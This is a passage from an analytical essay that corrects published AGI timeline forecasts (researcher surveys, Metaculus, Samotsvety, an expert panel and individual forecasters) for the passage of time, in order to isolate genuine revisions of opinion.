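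Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait for a 50% chance, excluding extreme answers, fell for 27 of the 32 tasks. For five of those 27, it fell by less than the fourteen months that had passed, so the implied date still moved later. For Angry Birds, one of the five, the wait fell by about 0.2 years, with a 95% interval from 0.6 years longer to 1.1 years shorter.

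Among the 32 tasks, waiting time fell most for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, by about six years (interval 2.4 to 9.7). Even after subtracting fourteen months, the whole interval implies earlier arrival. But the drop's p-value of .0038 does not meet the strict threshold that the HLMI result met.

### When non-arrival is in dispute

The calculation assumes that AI has not achieved the task by the second survey, which was doubtful or false for several tasks. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019. The 2019 survey dropped its poker question for that reason. The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept theirs because Grace and colleagues included every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. A respondent who considered Pluribus good enough to win the World Series of Poker should have answered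 "zero years", and one who disagreed should have named a future date, so the average of their answers is not a forecast of when AI will reach that level.

Some respondents gave zero years as the time until a 90% chance that AI could do a task. In 2019, at least one gave this answer for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant does, and at least one gave it for translating text as well as an untrained bilingual person can. In 2016, at least one gave it for recognizing an object after seeing a single example. Fitted gamma curves represent these answers badly. They start at the survey date, so they can only represent the belief that a task is already feasible as a belief that it will become feasible within days or months.

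The ESPAI definition makes such disagreements hard to settle, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, even if none chooses to. By 2022, no large laboratory had seriously attempted Angry Birds, and university teams with modest computing power had won most years of the annual contest. The organizers suspected that the task was not yet feasible, but the lack of a success was weak evidence for this, since hardly anybody with the means had tried.

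Suppose a forecaster thinks that if Angry Birds had become feasible by late 2019, there is a 50% chance this would have gone unnoticed. She keeps about 18 points of the 37% probability assigned to the elapsed years as the chance that the task is already feasible. Her new median is about 2021.3 instead of 2022.0, and elapsed time accounts for 0.7 years of the slip instead of 1.4.

Partial successes can also be disputed. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server for the strategy game *StarCraft II* but did not beat the very best, and *Forecasting AI Progress* did not count this as success. It also noted that language models might already have been able to write a good history essay or answer simple factual questions better than a person, but that nobody seemed to have tested them against the survey's exact descriptions.

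### The change of question in 2019

The 2019 survey tried to avoid these arguments by asking when a task would be "achieved and made public". Outsiders can check public achievement far more easily than feasibility, but it comes later. Under the 2016 definition, a task could be feasible for almost a year before any laboratory completed it, even if one started immediately. The gap could be much longer if no laboratory tried.

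Because of the new wording, a move to an earlier date is stronger evidence of a revised forecast than a move to a later one. If the 2019 respondents expected public achievement sooner than the 2016 respondents had expected feasibility, the wording can't explain the difference, whereas it could explain a later date by itself. Elapsed time also pushes dates later, so the two effects add up for tasks that moved later, and both make the revision look smaller than it was for tasks that moved earlier.

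A gap of one year would account for all of the remaining revision for Angry Birds, translation and the history essay. It would leave 0.4 years unexplained for laundry and 1.6 for phone banking, though laboratories might also put off those two tasks for lack of interest. This is little evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about any of the five tasks.

Some task descriptions also changed. The essay task in the ESPAI was for a high-school class, while the 2019 version was a ten-page essay for a college class, which is harder. The ESPAI required a robot to assemble any LEGO set with non-specialized hardware, but the 2019 survey allowed specialized hardware, which made the task easier. The 50% date for LEGO fell from 2035.3 to 2028.4, and the easier task may explain some of that drop.

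### Checking the 2016 curves against events

The estimate of how much of a change is due to elapsed time depends on the accuracy of the early part of the original curve. If the 2016 respondents had put far too much probability on the first few years, the calculation would attribute too much of each later slip to elapsed time. Nobody can check this yet for HLMI, but some of the shorter-term tasks have been resolved.

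*Forecasting AI Progress* added up the probabilities that the 2016 curves gave to each task being achieved by January 2022 and got 3.92 expected achievements. Two had occurred, Atari and poker. To check whether chance could explain the shortfall, it simulated 10,000 sets of outcomes from the curves, and 95% of the totals lay between one and seven. The 2019 curves gave 1.65 expected achievements, with a range of zero to four, and one had occurred.

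Both results are consistent with well-judged forecasts, though neither test is demanding. The simulation treats the tasks as independent, but a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many of them together, so the true ranges should be wider. The forecasts were also about feasibility, while the comparison counts public achievements, which should make the forecasts look too optimistic. Even so, the total probability that the calculation removes was probably not wildly wrong.

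The curves did less well at predicting which tasks would be achieved first. By January 2022, the 2016 curves had reached a probability of about 68% for Angry Birds and about 6% for Atari, but only Atari was on the list of achievements. The curve for poker reached 50% in mid-2021, about two years after the poker program Pluribus.

In February 2023, an analyst scored the 2016 answers on all 32 tasks, using the medians from respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. Those medians implied that about nine tasks would be achieved by then, and the analyst judged that ten had been. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (one if achieved, zero if not), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score zero, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait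 by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so respondents showed some skill in this larger set at telling nearer tasks from more distant ones.

These results support the early part of the 2016 curves, but they depend on one person's judgments. After readers objected, the analyst changed the judgments on *StarCraft* and on explaining moves in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting the high-school essay as achieved, because of a chatbot released shortly afterward, would have raised it to 0.24. The analyst also judged that AI had not beaten professionals at all Atari games, the task the 2019 survey team had counted as achieved three years earlier.

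One critic thought the 2016 respondents had merely been lucky, because the 2022 answers looked poor. For several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months of the 2022 survey, the median forecast was still around five years away, and AI had achieved at least one task before the survey began. The analyst agreed that respondents seemed badly informed about recent progress, but found some of the medians reasonable. The median for answering open-ended factual questions had fallen from ten years to about three, and the median for producing a Top 40 song had fallen from ten to about five.

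Carrying the 2016 answers forward makes waits of this length less surprising. Someone starting from the 2016 forecasts who believed in mid-2022 that AI could do neither task, and had learned nothing else, should have given about five years for the open-ended questions and six for the song. The 2022 respondents gave shorter waits for both, so they had revised toward earlier arrival. Where they named a future date for something AI could already do, they were wrong about the state of the technology in 2022, but that error does not show that the 2016 forecasts were lucky.

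## The Metaculus forecasts of AGI since 2020

Researcher surveys are a year or more apart, but Metaculus forecasters can change their answers on any day, so the site's two AGI questions show reversals that happen between surveys. The published Metaculus curves are harder to interpret than survey results because they mix forecasts made at different times and leave some probability on dates that have already passed. All the splits below are new calculations from published medians and quartiles.

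### How the community forecast is built

Forecasters on a Metaculus date question use sliders to enter a probability distribution over dates. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, called logistic distributions, and some questions let them put probability beyond the end of the displayed range. Forecasters don't bet money. The site scores each forecast for as long as it stands, which rewards people for keeping their forecasts current.

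To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each person and numbers them from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the community curve is the weighted average of the individual curves. On a question with N forecasters, it takes roughly √N new or updated forecasts to change the result substantially. For example, when one of the AGI questions had 298 forecasters, almost 18 new predictions arrived in a week and the median moved from 2043 to 2039.

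These weights heavily favor recent forecasts. If 1,800 people have active forecasts, the newest 57 or so carry half the total weight and the newest 200 carry more than 90%. The number of forecasters Metaculus displays beside each question is therefore much larger than the number whose opinions determine the median.

Forecasts can now also expire. In early 2025 Metaculus announced that forecasters could withdraw a prediction they no longer wanted to maintain. By default, the site now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it first. Users can change that percentage. The default does little to remove old forecasts from long questions, because an untouched forecast can stand for eight years on a question that stays open for 80. Withdrawals don't change the community forecasts recorded on earlier dates, so the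 history still includes the old forecasts that were standing at the time.

### Probability on dates that have passed

Someone who entered a forecast in 2023 and forgot about it may have put substantial probability on 2024 and 2025. After those years pass, her forecast still counts toward the average, unchanged. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gave forgetfulness as one reason the site's AGI forecasts might be inconsistent with one another.

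The reaffirm button can make this worse. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* presents it as a way to refresh forecasts that a user still stands by, by entering the same prediction again with a new date. That works for a yes-or-no question, but on a date question, repeating an old curve exactly also repeats the probability it put on years that have since passed, now with the weight of a new forecast. Even a curve drawn today can put probability on past dates, because a logistic distribution has no cutoff at the present.

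Forecasters may have put some of this probability on past dates deliberately. Metaculus asks for the date when the criteria are met, even if the site confirms it later. A forecaster who suspects that published results already satisfy the weak question's tests should therefore put some probability on a past date, and an analyst should keep that probability.

The quartiles give a rough estimate of the total probability on dates already past. In mid-2026 the weak AGI question had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026 and a median of 3 September 2027, so cumulative probability rose by 25 points in a little over 11 months, or about 2.2 points a month. At that rate, the period from the start of July to 23 September would hold about six points, leaving 19% on dates already past. A single logistic curve with the same median and lower quartile would put 20% there. Alternatively, forecasters really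 saw a one-in-four chance of weak AGI within about three months, but that is hard to reconcile with their giving only another 25% to the following year.

Removing the fifth of the probability that falls on dates already past moves the median from September 2027 to mid-2028, the point by which the original forecast gave a 60% chance of AGI.

For a split between two dates, the correction matters mainly for the later forecast. Carrying the earlier forecast forward already discards all probability before the later date, including any that was out of date when the forecast was made. The formula doesn't remove out-of-date probability from the later forecast, so an uncorrected comparison makes the revision look more favorable to early arrival than it was.

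### The published dates

| Forecast made | Weak question: median (quartiles) | Strong question: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| January 2025 | | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 (December 2025 to March 2032) | |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
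| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January or February 2026 | February 2028 | November 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The 2022 and 2023 dates, and the weak question's 2050, come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article appeared between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2023, and dates the earlier forecasts to "about a year ago". The strong question's first entry is a date calculated from a wait of about 50 years. The last two rows come from undated question lists on Metaculus. The mid-2026 list includes a question that was resolved using figures for 15 May 2026. The spring list must be older because it shows fewer comments under both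 AGI questions.

### The upward drift of 2021

The strong question's median drifted later throughout 2021, according to a commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The commenter found this odd because that year's research had repeatedly shown that larger models trained on more data performed better. Another commenter described the forecast before 2022 as "trending up slowly", but neither said how large the change was.

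Elapsed time alone predicts a slow rise. When the median is about 35 years away, a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard should move her date one year later for each year without AGI, and one whose distribution has a long tail might move it two years. Only a rise of more than about two years during 2021 would be clear evidence of growing pessimism, and "slowly" doesn't suggest a rise that steep.

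Forecasters impressed by the year's research should have moved their AGI dates earlier, or at least left them unchanged. If the median date instead moved about a year later, they had treated the research as roughly what they already expected.

Over the longer period, the forecasts moved earlier. The weak question's median fell by more than seven years between early 2020 and spring 2022, even though the passage of time without arrival should, by itself, have raised it. But only about 20 people had answered at the start, so the 2050 figure is a poor baseline.

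### The collapse of 2022 and 2023

In about a year, the weak question's median fell from October 2042 to January 2026. Elapsed time cannot explain any of this drop, because time passing without AGI never makes a median earlier. The quartiles for 2022 are missing, so the table again uses an assumed elapsed-time shift of one to two years later for each median.

| Question | Spring 2022 | Carried forward a year | Spring 2023 | Revision part |
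|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | October 2042 | late 2043 to late 2044 | January 2026 | 18 to 19 years earlier |
| Strong | mid-2057 | mid-2058 to mid-2059 | October 2031 | 27 to 28 years earlier |

These drops are so large that the assumed shape of the curve hardly matters. Stale probability can't explain them either, because probability on past dates could hardly move a median 20 years away by decades.

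The size of these changes is easier to judge in probabilities than in years. When the community's median for weak AGI was October 2042, a constant hazard would have implied about a 12% chance of arrival by January 2026. A year later, the community put the chance of arrival by that date at 50%.

New evidence is the most obvious explanation for the change. The Decoder attributed it to advances in language models, and replies to the forum post list several systems from early 2022, including DeepMind's Gato and Flamingo, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed within about a year. Several of the weak question's tests concern language or school mathematics, and language models were improving quickly at both.

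A separate Metaculus question supports this explanation, though its data cover a longer period than the collapse. It concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the community's probability of a pass rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in late October 2024. Waiting can't raise the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, so forecasters revised their estimate upward by at least 54 percentage points.

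Turnover among forecasters is a serious rival explanation for the size of the fall. The weak question had 747 forecasters when The Decoder wrote about it. Of these, the 100 with the newest forecasts carry about 86% of the weight. If 100 newcomers gave weak AGI an average probability of 56% by January 2026, while the other 647 still gave it 12%, the community median would be January 2026 even though nobody had changed their mind.

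The published medians don't rule out that turnover among forecasters caused some of the drop. A year of news about chatbots could well have attracted people who already expected AGI soon. The survey of researchers also moved toward earlier arrival at that time, largely for reasons other than turnover, so opinion really was changing. Turnover on Metaculus probably made the median fall further than the typical forecaster's estimate did.

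Forecasters might also have begun to read the tests more generously, which the criteria allow. The strong question accepts a demonstration "sufficiently similar" to the model-car assembly, and requires a Turing test that the site's administrators consider well designed. Administrators can also issue clarifications while a question is open. On the weak question, an outsider can hardly check whether a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT papers, so the resolution depends heavily on how strictly the site applies that condition.

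The gap between the medians of the weak question and the strong one, which also requires a robot, shrank from almost 15 years to less than six. It should have widened if leniency about text-based tests had driven the fall in the medians. Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because the same rise in probability moves a distant median further. Still, forecasters seem to have changed their expectations of AI in general, including its physical abilities. New evidence probably explains most of the revision, though new forecasters made an unknown and possibly large contribution.

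### A four-month slip in 2025

Correcting for elapsed time changes the collapse only slightly, but it can reverse the apparent meaning of a small change. The weak question's median was October 2027 in February 2025 and February 2028 about a year later, so the community appeared to have become slightly more pessimistic.

The 2025 curve had its lower quartile in December 2025, so about 27% of its probability lay before February 2026. Discarding that 27% moves the median to the original curve's 63.6% point. Linear interpolation between the original median and upper quartile, which were about four years and five months apart, puts that point in about March 2030. The median that forecasters gave was two years earlier than that, so they appear to have revised their forecast two years toward earlier arrival, even though their median moved four months later.

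The straight line probably puts the carried-forward median somewhat too late, because arrival curves tend to be steeper just after the median. A smooth curve through the three published points puts that median in the second half of 2029, which makes the revision about a year and a half.

Excluding probability on dates that had already passed shrinks the revision further. If the early 2026 curve had the same shape as the one in the spring 2026 list, about 17% of its probability fell on such dates. Removing that share moves the 2026 median from February 2028 to about May 2029, which leaves a revision of ten months from March 2030. The share would have to be about 28% to eliminate the revision, but it must have been below 25% because the lower quartile in the spring list was still in the future.

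Checking the upper quartiles requires less guesswork. In both February 2025 and spring 2026, the curve reached 75% in March 2032. If forecasters had learned only that weak AGI had not arrived, the probability by that date should have fallen to about 64%. It is still about 70% after removing the 17% of probability that the later curve placed on dates already past.

Treating the community curve as one person's belief tends to overstate the effect of elapsed time, as it does for surveys. If each forecaster updated separately, that effect could be much smaller, and the upward revision in the March 2032 probability could be from about zero to six points. The evidence therefore favors a modest revision toward earlier arrival and does not support the idea that the slip came from growing doubt.

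### The strong question in the same year

The strong question's median moved much further, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026. Wiblin (2026), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, rounds this 28-month move to two and a half years and explains why opinion changed. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had led people to hope that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier tasks. By late 2025 it had carried over less than they hoped. Analysts also concluded that much of the improvement came from giving models more time to think, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips.

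Some of the 28-month shift comes from a year passing without AGI. In December 2024, the community gave strong AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. A year without AGI should have moved the median later by between six months and two years, depending on how much of the first 25% fell in 2025 and how steeply the curve rose after the median. Wiblin's reasons may well be right, but they are needed to explain only the remaining shift of between about four months and just under two years.

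During 2025, forecasters on the strong question became more pessimistic, while those on the weak question probably did not. The tests may explain the difference, because doubts about whether AI can handle unfamiliar practical work matter more for assembling a model car than for taking an SAT paper. The two questions also attract different people, so the contrast need not mean that anyone held both views.

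### The 2026 reversal

Opinion was already turning again when Wiblin recorded the episode in late January 2026. In July 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called that episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had begun to trust AI agents with long projects in December 2025, thanks to Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.5. The length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR, was now doubling every four months instead of every seven. Wiblin also listed evidence that extra thinking time had mattered less than analysts believed, which undercut one of the main reasons for the pessimism of 2025.

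The strong question's median fell from November 2033 to November 2030 in about half a year. Because AGI did not arrive in that time, the median should have moved four to eight months later, so the revision toward earlier arrival was more than three years. The median fell by 27 of those 36 months between the two 2026 lists.

Forecasts on the weak question show the same turn. Carrying the February 2025 forecast forward to mid-2026 gives a median of about August 2030. The community's actual median was September 2027, or mid-2028 after excluding the fifth of the forecast that fell on dates already past. Forecasters had thus moved their estimates two to three years earlier, a much firmer result than the one for early 2026.

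Turnover again limits what this shows about individuals. Metaculus listed 1,900 forecasters, to the nearest hundred, on the strong question both times, so at most about 100 people could have joined in between. But if every forecast still counted, the newest 100 would have about 70% of the weight.

The mid-2026 medians are now out of date. Someone who held those forecasts and has since learned only that neither system has arrived should, in early December 2026, have a median of around the end of 2028 for weak AGI. For strong AGI, the median should be between mid-2031 and late 2032, depending on how much of the forecast's probability was already on past dates. If newer community medians are earlier than these after the analyst removes any probability on past dates, they would be a further revision toward early arrival.

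### Extending the trend to the present

In spring 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the strong question's median against the date of each forecast, using code by Rylan Schaeffer. In a straight-line fit, the predicted date of AGI moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If the line were extended, the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a shift of 6.5 years per calendar year and a crossing in June 2025.

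One reply to the post pointed out that a single line described neither part of the series, which rose through 2021 and then dropped sharply. Someone then fitted a line to only the forecasts from 2022 onward. It fell by 16 years per year and implied that AGI would arrive on October 31, 2023. Another commenter read the same points as a single steep update in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch.

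The first line already fit poorly when the post appeared. Its slope and crossing date imply a median of about 2039 or 2040 in spring 2023, while the post put strong AGI about ten years away, in roughly 2033. By January 2025 the line had come down to 2030, only a year and a half from the actual median of July 2031. At the crossing in October 2025, the community's median was June 2033, so the line was almost eight years too early, and the steeper line had already failed by then.

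A forecaster who expected her estimate to keep falling until it met the present would have reason to lower it now. The extrapolation therefore works only if the community is predictably slow to update and stays slow in the same way for years. Even then, a median that reaches today's date means the community thinks AGI has probably arrived already, and the trend in its past forecasts is weak evidence of that arrival.

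### Whether the revisions were predictable

Removing the effect of elapsed time from the strong question leaves four revisions.

| Period | Published change in median | Elapsed-time part | Revision part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to spring 2023 | 26 years earlier | 1 to 2 years later | 27 to 28 years earlier |
| Spring 2023 to January 2025 | 3 months earlier | 1 to 2 years later | 1 to 2 years earlier |
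| January 2025 to January 2026 | 28 months later | 6 months to 2 years later | 4 months to almost 2 years later |
| January 2026 to mid-2026 | 3 years earlier | 4 to 8 months later | more than 3 years earlier |

In the second row, the median barely moved for more than a year and a half, but for it to stay there as time passed, forecasters had to keep revising toward earlier arrival.

Three of the four revisions are in the same direction, which would happen fairly often by chance. A forecaster who noticed the first two and bet on a third would have lost in 2025. Also, the averaging rule applies to probabilities, not medians, so even a longer run of successively earlier medians would not show incoherence.

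The size of the collapse is only mild evidence against the community. If the community gave weak AGI a 12% chance of arriving by January 2026, a coherent forecaster with that estimate could have had up to a 24% chance of raising it to 50% a year later. For the Turing test, the chance of going from 26% to 80% could have been almost one in three. Forecasters may have known in 2022 that a breakthrough in language models would change their minds, but not expected one so soon.

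The community forecast should be somewhat predictable over days or weeks because forecasters do not all respond to important news at the same time. Some update at once and others when they next log in, so the median can keep moving in one direction even if each person updates fully and correctly. Correlated daily changes would therefore reflect how often people log in as well as how well they reason.

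Todd gives more direct reason to suspect that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. His review of forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026 found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress on most of the measures he checked. He had often placed his own forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. This was not necessarily a reasoning error, since someone who thinks the two trends equally likely should forecast somewhere between them and expect to be too slow half the time. Underestimating benchmark scores also does not show that the AGI dates were too late, because the weak and strong questions depend on tests that few laboratories are trying to pass.

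The site's full history would allow a better test than the published medians. An analyst could take the community's probability curve each month, remove the probability it places on dates already past, and track the chance of strong AGI by a fixed date such as 2035. Adjusting each month's figure only for another month passing without AGI, then comparing it with the next month's actual figure, would isolate the revisions. Restricting the sample to people who forecast in both months would remove most of the effect of turnover among forecasters. Several years of monthly data would give dozens of revisions instead of four. However, they would all come from a single course of events, and one surprise such as ChatGPT could dominate the result.

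## The same people asked again

When the same people forecast twice, turnover can't contribute to the revision part, so any change in the group's date must come from changed answers. Those answers can differ even if nobody has changed their mind, because people seldom answer the same questionnaire in quite the same way on two different days. Some repeat forecasters also explain each move, which lets an analyst divide the revision into new evidence, corrections to a method and changes in what the forecast refers to. These forecasters hardly ever mention elapsed time, so the carried-forward figures below are again new calculations.

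Surveying the same people twice also helps a small survey measure change more precisely. Let σ be the spread of answers within a round, ρ the correlation between a person's two answers, and n the number of people in each round. The variance of the average change is 2σ²/n if each round has new people, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n if both rounds have the same people. With a correlation of one half, a survey of 49 matched respondents measures change as precisely as one with 98 new people in each round. If people answer almost at random, ρ is near zero and matching adds almost no precision.

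### The 2016 respondents in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The team knew of no earlier AI survey that had done this. It received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These 49 saw the 2016 wording of the HLMI question, in the same version (years or probabilities) as before. Their pooled median moved from 2062 to 2076.

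About 3.35 years separated the two surveys. The two curve shapes used earlier for the published 2016 forecast put 3.2% and 3.7% of the probability in that interval. The 2019 team's method produces steeper curves with less early probability, so 1% to 4% is a fair range. The carried-forward median is then the 50.5% to 52% point of the old curve. At the slopes assumed earlier for 2016 (0.6 to 1.1 points a year), that point comes between half a year and a little over three years after 2062. Elapsed time therefore explains at most about three of the 14 years, so the 49 respondents' updating made their forecast 11 to 13 years later.

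That is a large revision, but the evidence for it is thin. The team tested whether the forecast had moved at all and found no significant difference between the two curves. Since non-arrival alone should have moved it a little, any revision beyond that is even easier to put down to chance. Of the people who replied, 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. This may be why the panel's 2016 date was already four years later than the full sample's, but it would bias the change only if people educated in Asia also revised differently.

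The new respondents in 2019 gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers analyzed in the same way. Adjusting the 2016 forecast for the time that had passed moves it to between late 2058 and 2061, so elapsed time alone can explain the two-year difference. The team described this as stability, which fits. However, the 2019 survey asked the new respondents about an easier milestone. If they had the same view of AI as the 2016 respondents, they should have given an earlier date, so the comparison could hide some growing doubt. The panel's answers also suggest growing doubt, but 49 people are too few to settle the question.

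### Samotsvety in January 2023

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, 2023) gives estimates from eight members, who met on 21 January. They defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The dates by which they thought it 50% likely averaged 2041.

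The group's previous public estimate, made a few months earlier, was 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. The post calls these figures "a bit lower" than the new ones. A straight line between the new points for 2030 and 2050 gives about 52% by late 2042, which is 20 points higher than the earlier estimate for that date. Elapsed time alone should have lowered the estimate by about a third of a point.

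Turnover can't explain a rise of that size. According to the post, nearly the same people took part both times. Their probabilities for 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%, so replacing the most skeptical member with the most bullish would raise the average of eight by only four points. The whole change would require about five such swaps. A difference in definition is harder to rule out, since the earlier question was only "similar".

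Samotsvety gave three reasons for the rise. Members had spent more time thinking, including about whether the arguments they came across were a biased selection. They had used the latest systems and seen what others were building on them. They had also come to rely less on Laplace's rule and similar priors, and more on reasoning about how AI would progress year by year. The last is a change of method, and moving away from the long tail of Laplace's rule may also reduce how far the median shifts in later forecasts with each year of waiting.

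The 2041 date now needs adjusting for the time that has passed since the forecast. The mean date for a 10% chance was 2026, so 10% to 15% of the probability will lie in the past by the end of the year. If no system can pass the group's test by then, the median becomes 2045 or 2046 and the chance by 2030 falls from 31% to between 19% and 23%. Updating each member's forecast before averaging gives nearly the same result as averaging first, because all eight members gave 10% dates between 2025 and 2028 and so lose similar shares of their probability.

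### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has followed a larger group of people since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

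In total, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) answered both times. The experts' mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean moved by 0.07.

Because the deadline is fixed, elapsed time should have lowered these numbers. The expected level is the lowest level on the scale plus the sum of the probabilities that AI will have reached each higher level by 2040. Time passing without AI reaching a level can't raise any of these probabilities. With constant hazards and probabilities like those of the eighth wave, nine such months would lower the expected level by about 0.05. Corrected for this, the experts revised upward by about 0.25 of a level and the superforecasters by about 0.44, slightly more than the published changes.

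Behind the averages, many participants' answers moved substantially in both directions. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Since the same people answered each time, new participants can't have caused the rise in the average. But part of the rise came from large increases modestly outnumbering large decreases, and some of those changes may be inconsistent answering. The shift is clearer in the level each person considered most likely. Among matched experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%.

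Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters may have made the larger revision because they had more to correct, and it roughly halved the gap between their forecasts and the experts'. But the public, which had underestimated progress just as much, barely changed its forecasts.

The eighth wave also included the panel's first question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Respondents estimated the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens,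 a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement does not come this century. Treating the median answers as one expert's forecast gives probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an unconditional median of about 2057. Either median can be compared with a later wave's, as long as both waves use the same kind. If the panel answers again in spring 2027 and has learned only that AGI has not arrived, the conditional median should be less than a year after 2050.

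A repeat survey would probably show a revision of some kind, because one of the panel's other forecasts had nearly been reached before the survey closed. When the wave opened, METR had put the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May.

### Fast progress that failed to appear

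Individual forecasters who publish their reasons sometimes cite the absence of evidence they had expected. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

Nearly eight months had passed since the earlier figures. If the 25% was spread evenly over 2025 to 2028, those months account for about four points of it, and removing them lowers the chance of arrival by 2029 to 22%. If he thought arrival in 2025 was much less likely than in 2028, the chance falls by less than a point. Elapsed time therefore explains between one and three points of the ten-point drop for 2029, and between half a point and two points of the five-point drop for 2033.

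The rest of the drop came from progress in 2025 being slower than Greenblatt had thought possible. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might bring very fast progress. Models might then have completed eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Redwood Research reports that this did not happen. The length of the tasks models could complete on METR's tests doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term. Progress had therefore sped up, but Greenblatt still had good reason to lower the probability of automation before 2029, because an even faster year had been one of the main ways it could happen.

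Coherence also constrains how he would have responded to a fast year, which did not occur. Suppose he had given the fast year a one-in-four chance. For his forecasts to average out, he must have been prepared to raise his probability of arrival by 2029 to somewhere between 43% and 51% after a fast year. Lowering that probability by seven to nine points after a disappointing year is reasonable only if he would have raised it by much more after a fast one.

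He moved half of the ten lost percentage points to the four years between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, raising the chance of automation in that period from 25% to 30%. He saw a case for raising the overall chance of automation by the start of 2033, because a steady, fairly fast trend made him more confident in extrapolating it, but he gave more weight to the absence of a jump.

By spring 2026 the revision had apparently reversed. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Greenblatt now seemed to expect AI sooner than at the start of 2025. Greenblatt had just corrected a recent description of those views in the same thread, and remarked that they "aren't that stable on reflection". This instability means that some of the difference between any two of a person's forecasts is noise, and following the same person doesn't remove it.

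### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members publish their medians every few months and explain most of the changes. It became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have an unusually long record of forecasts.

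AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Elapsed time is negligible compared with these changes, but the first three dates are only rough estimates of his AGI median. Lifland inferred 2070 and 2050 from Kokotajlo's chances of 30% and 40% by 2040, so the twenty-year drop between them reflects a rise of ten percentage points. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which may come before AGI.

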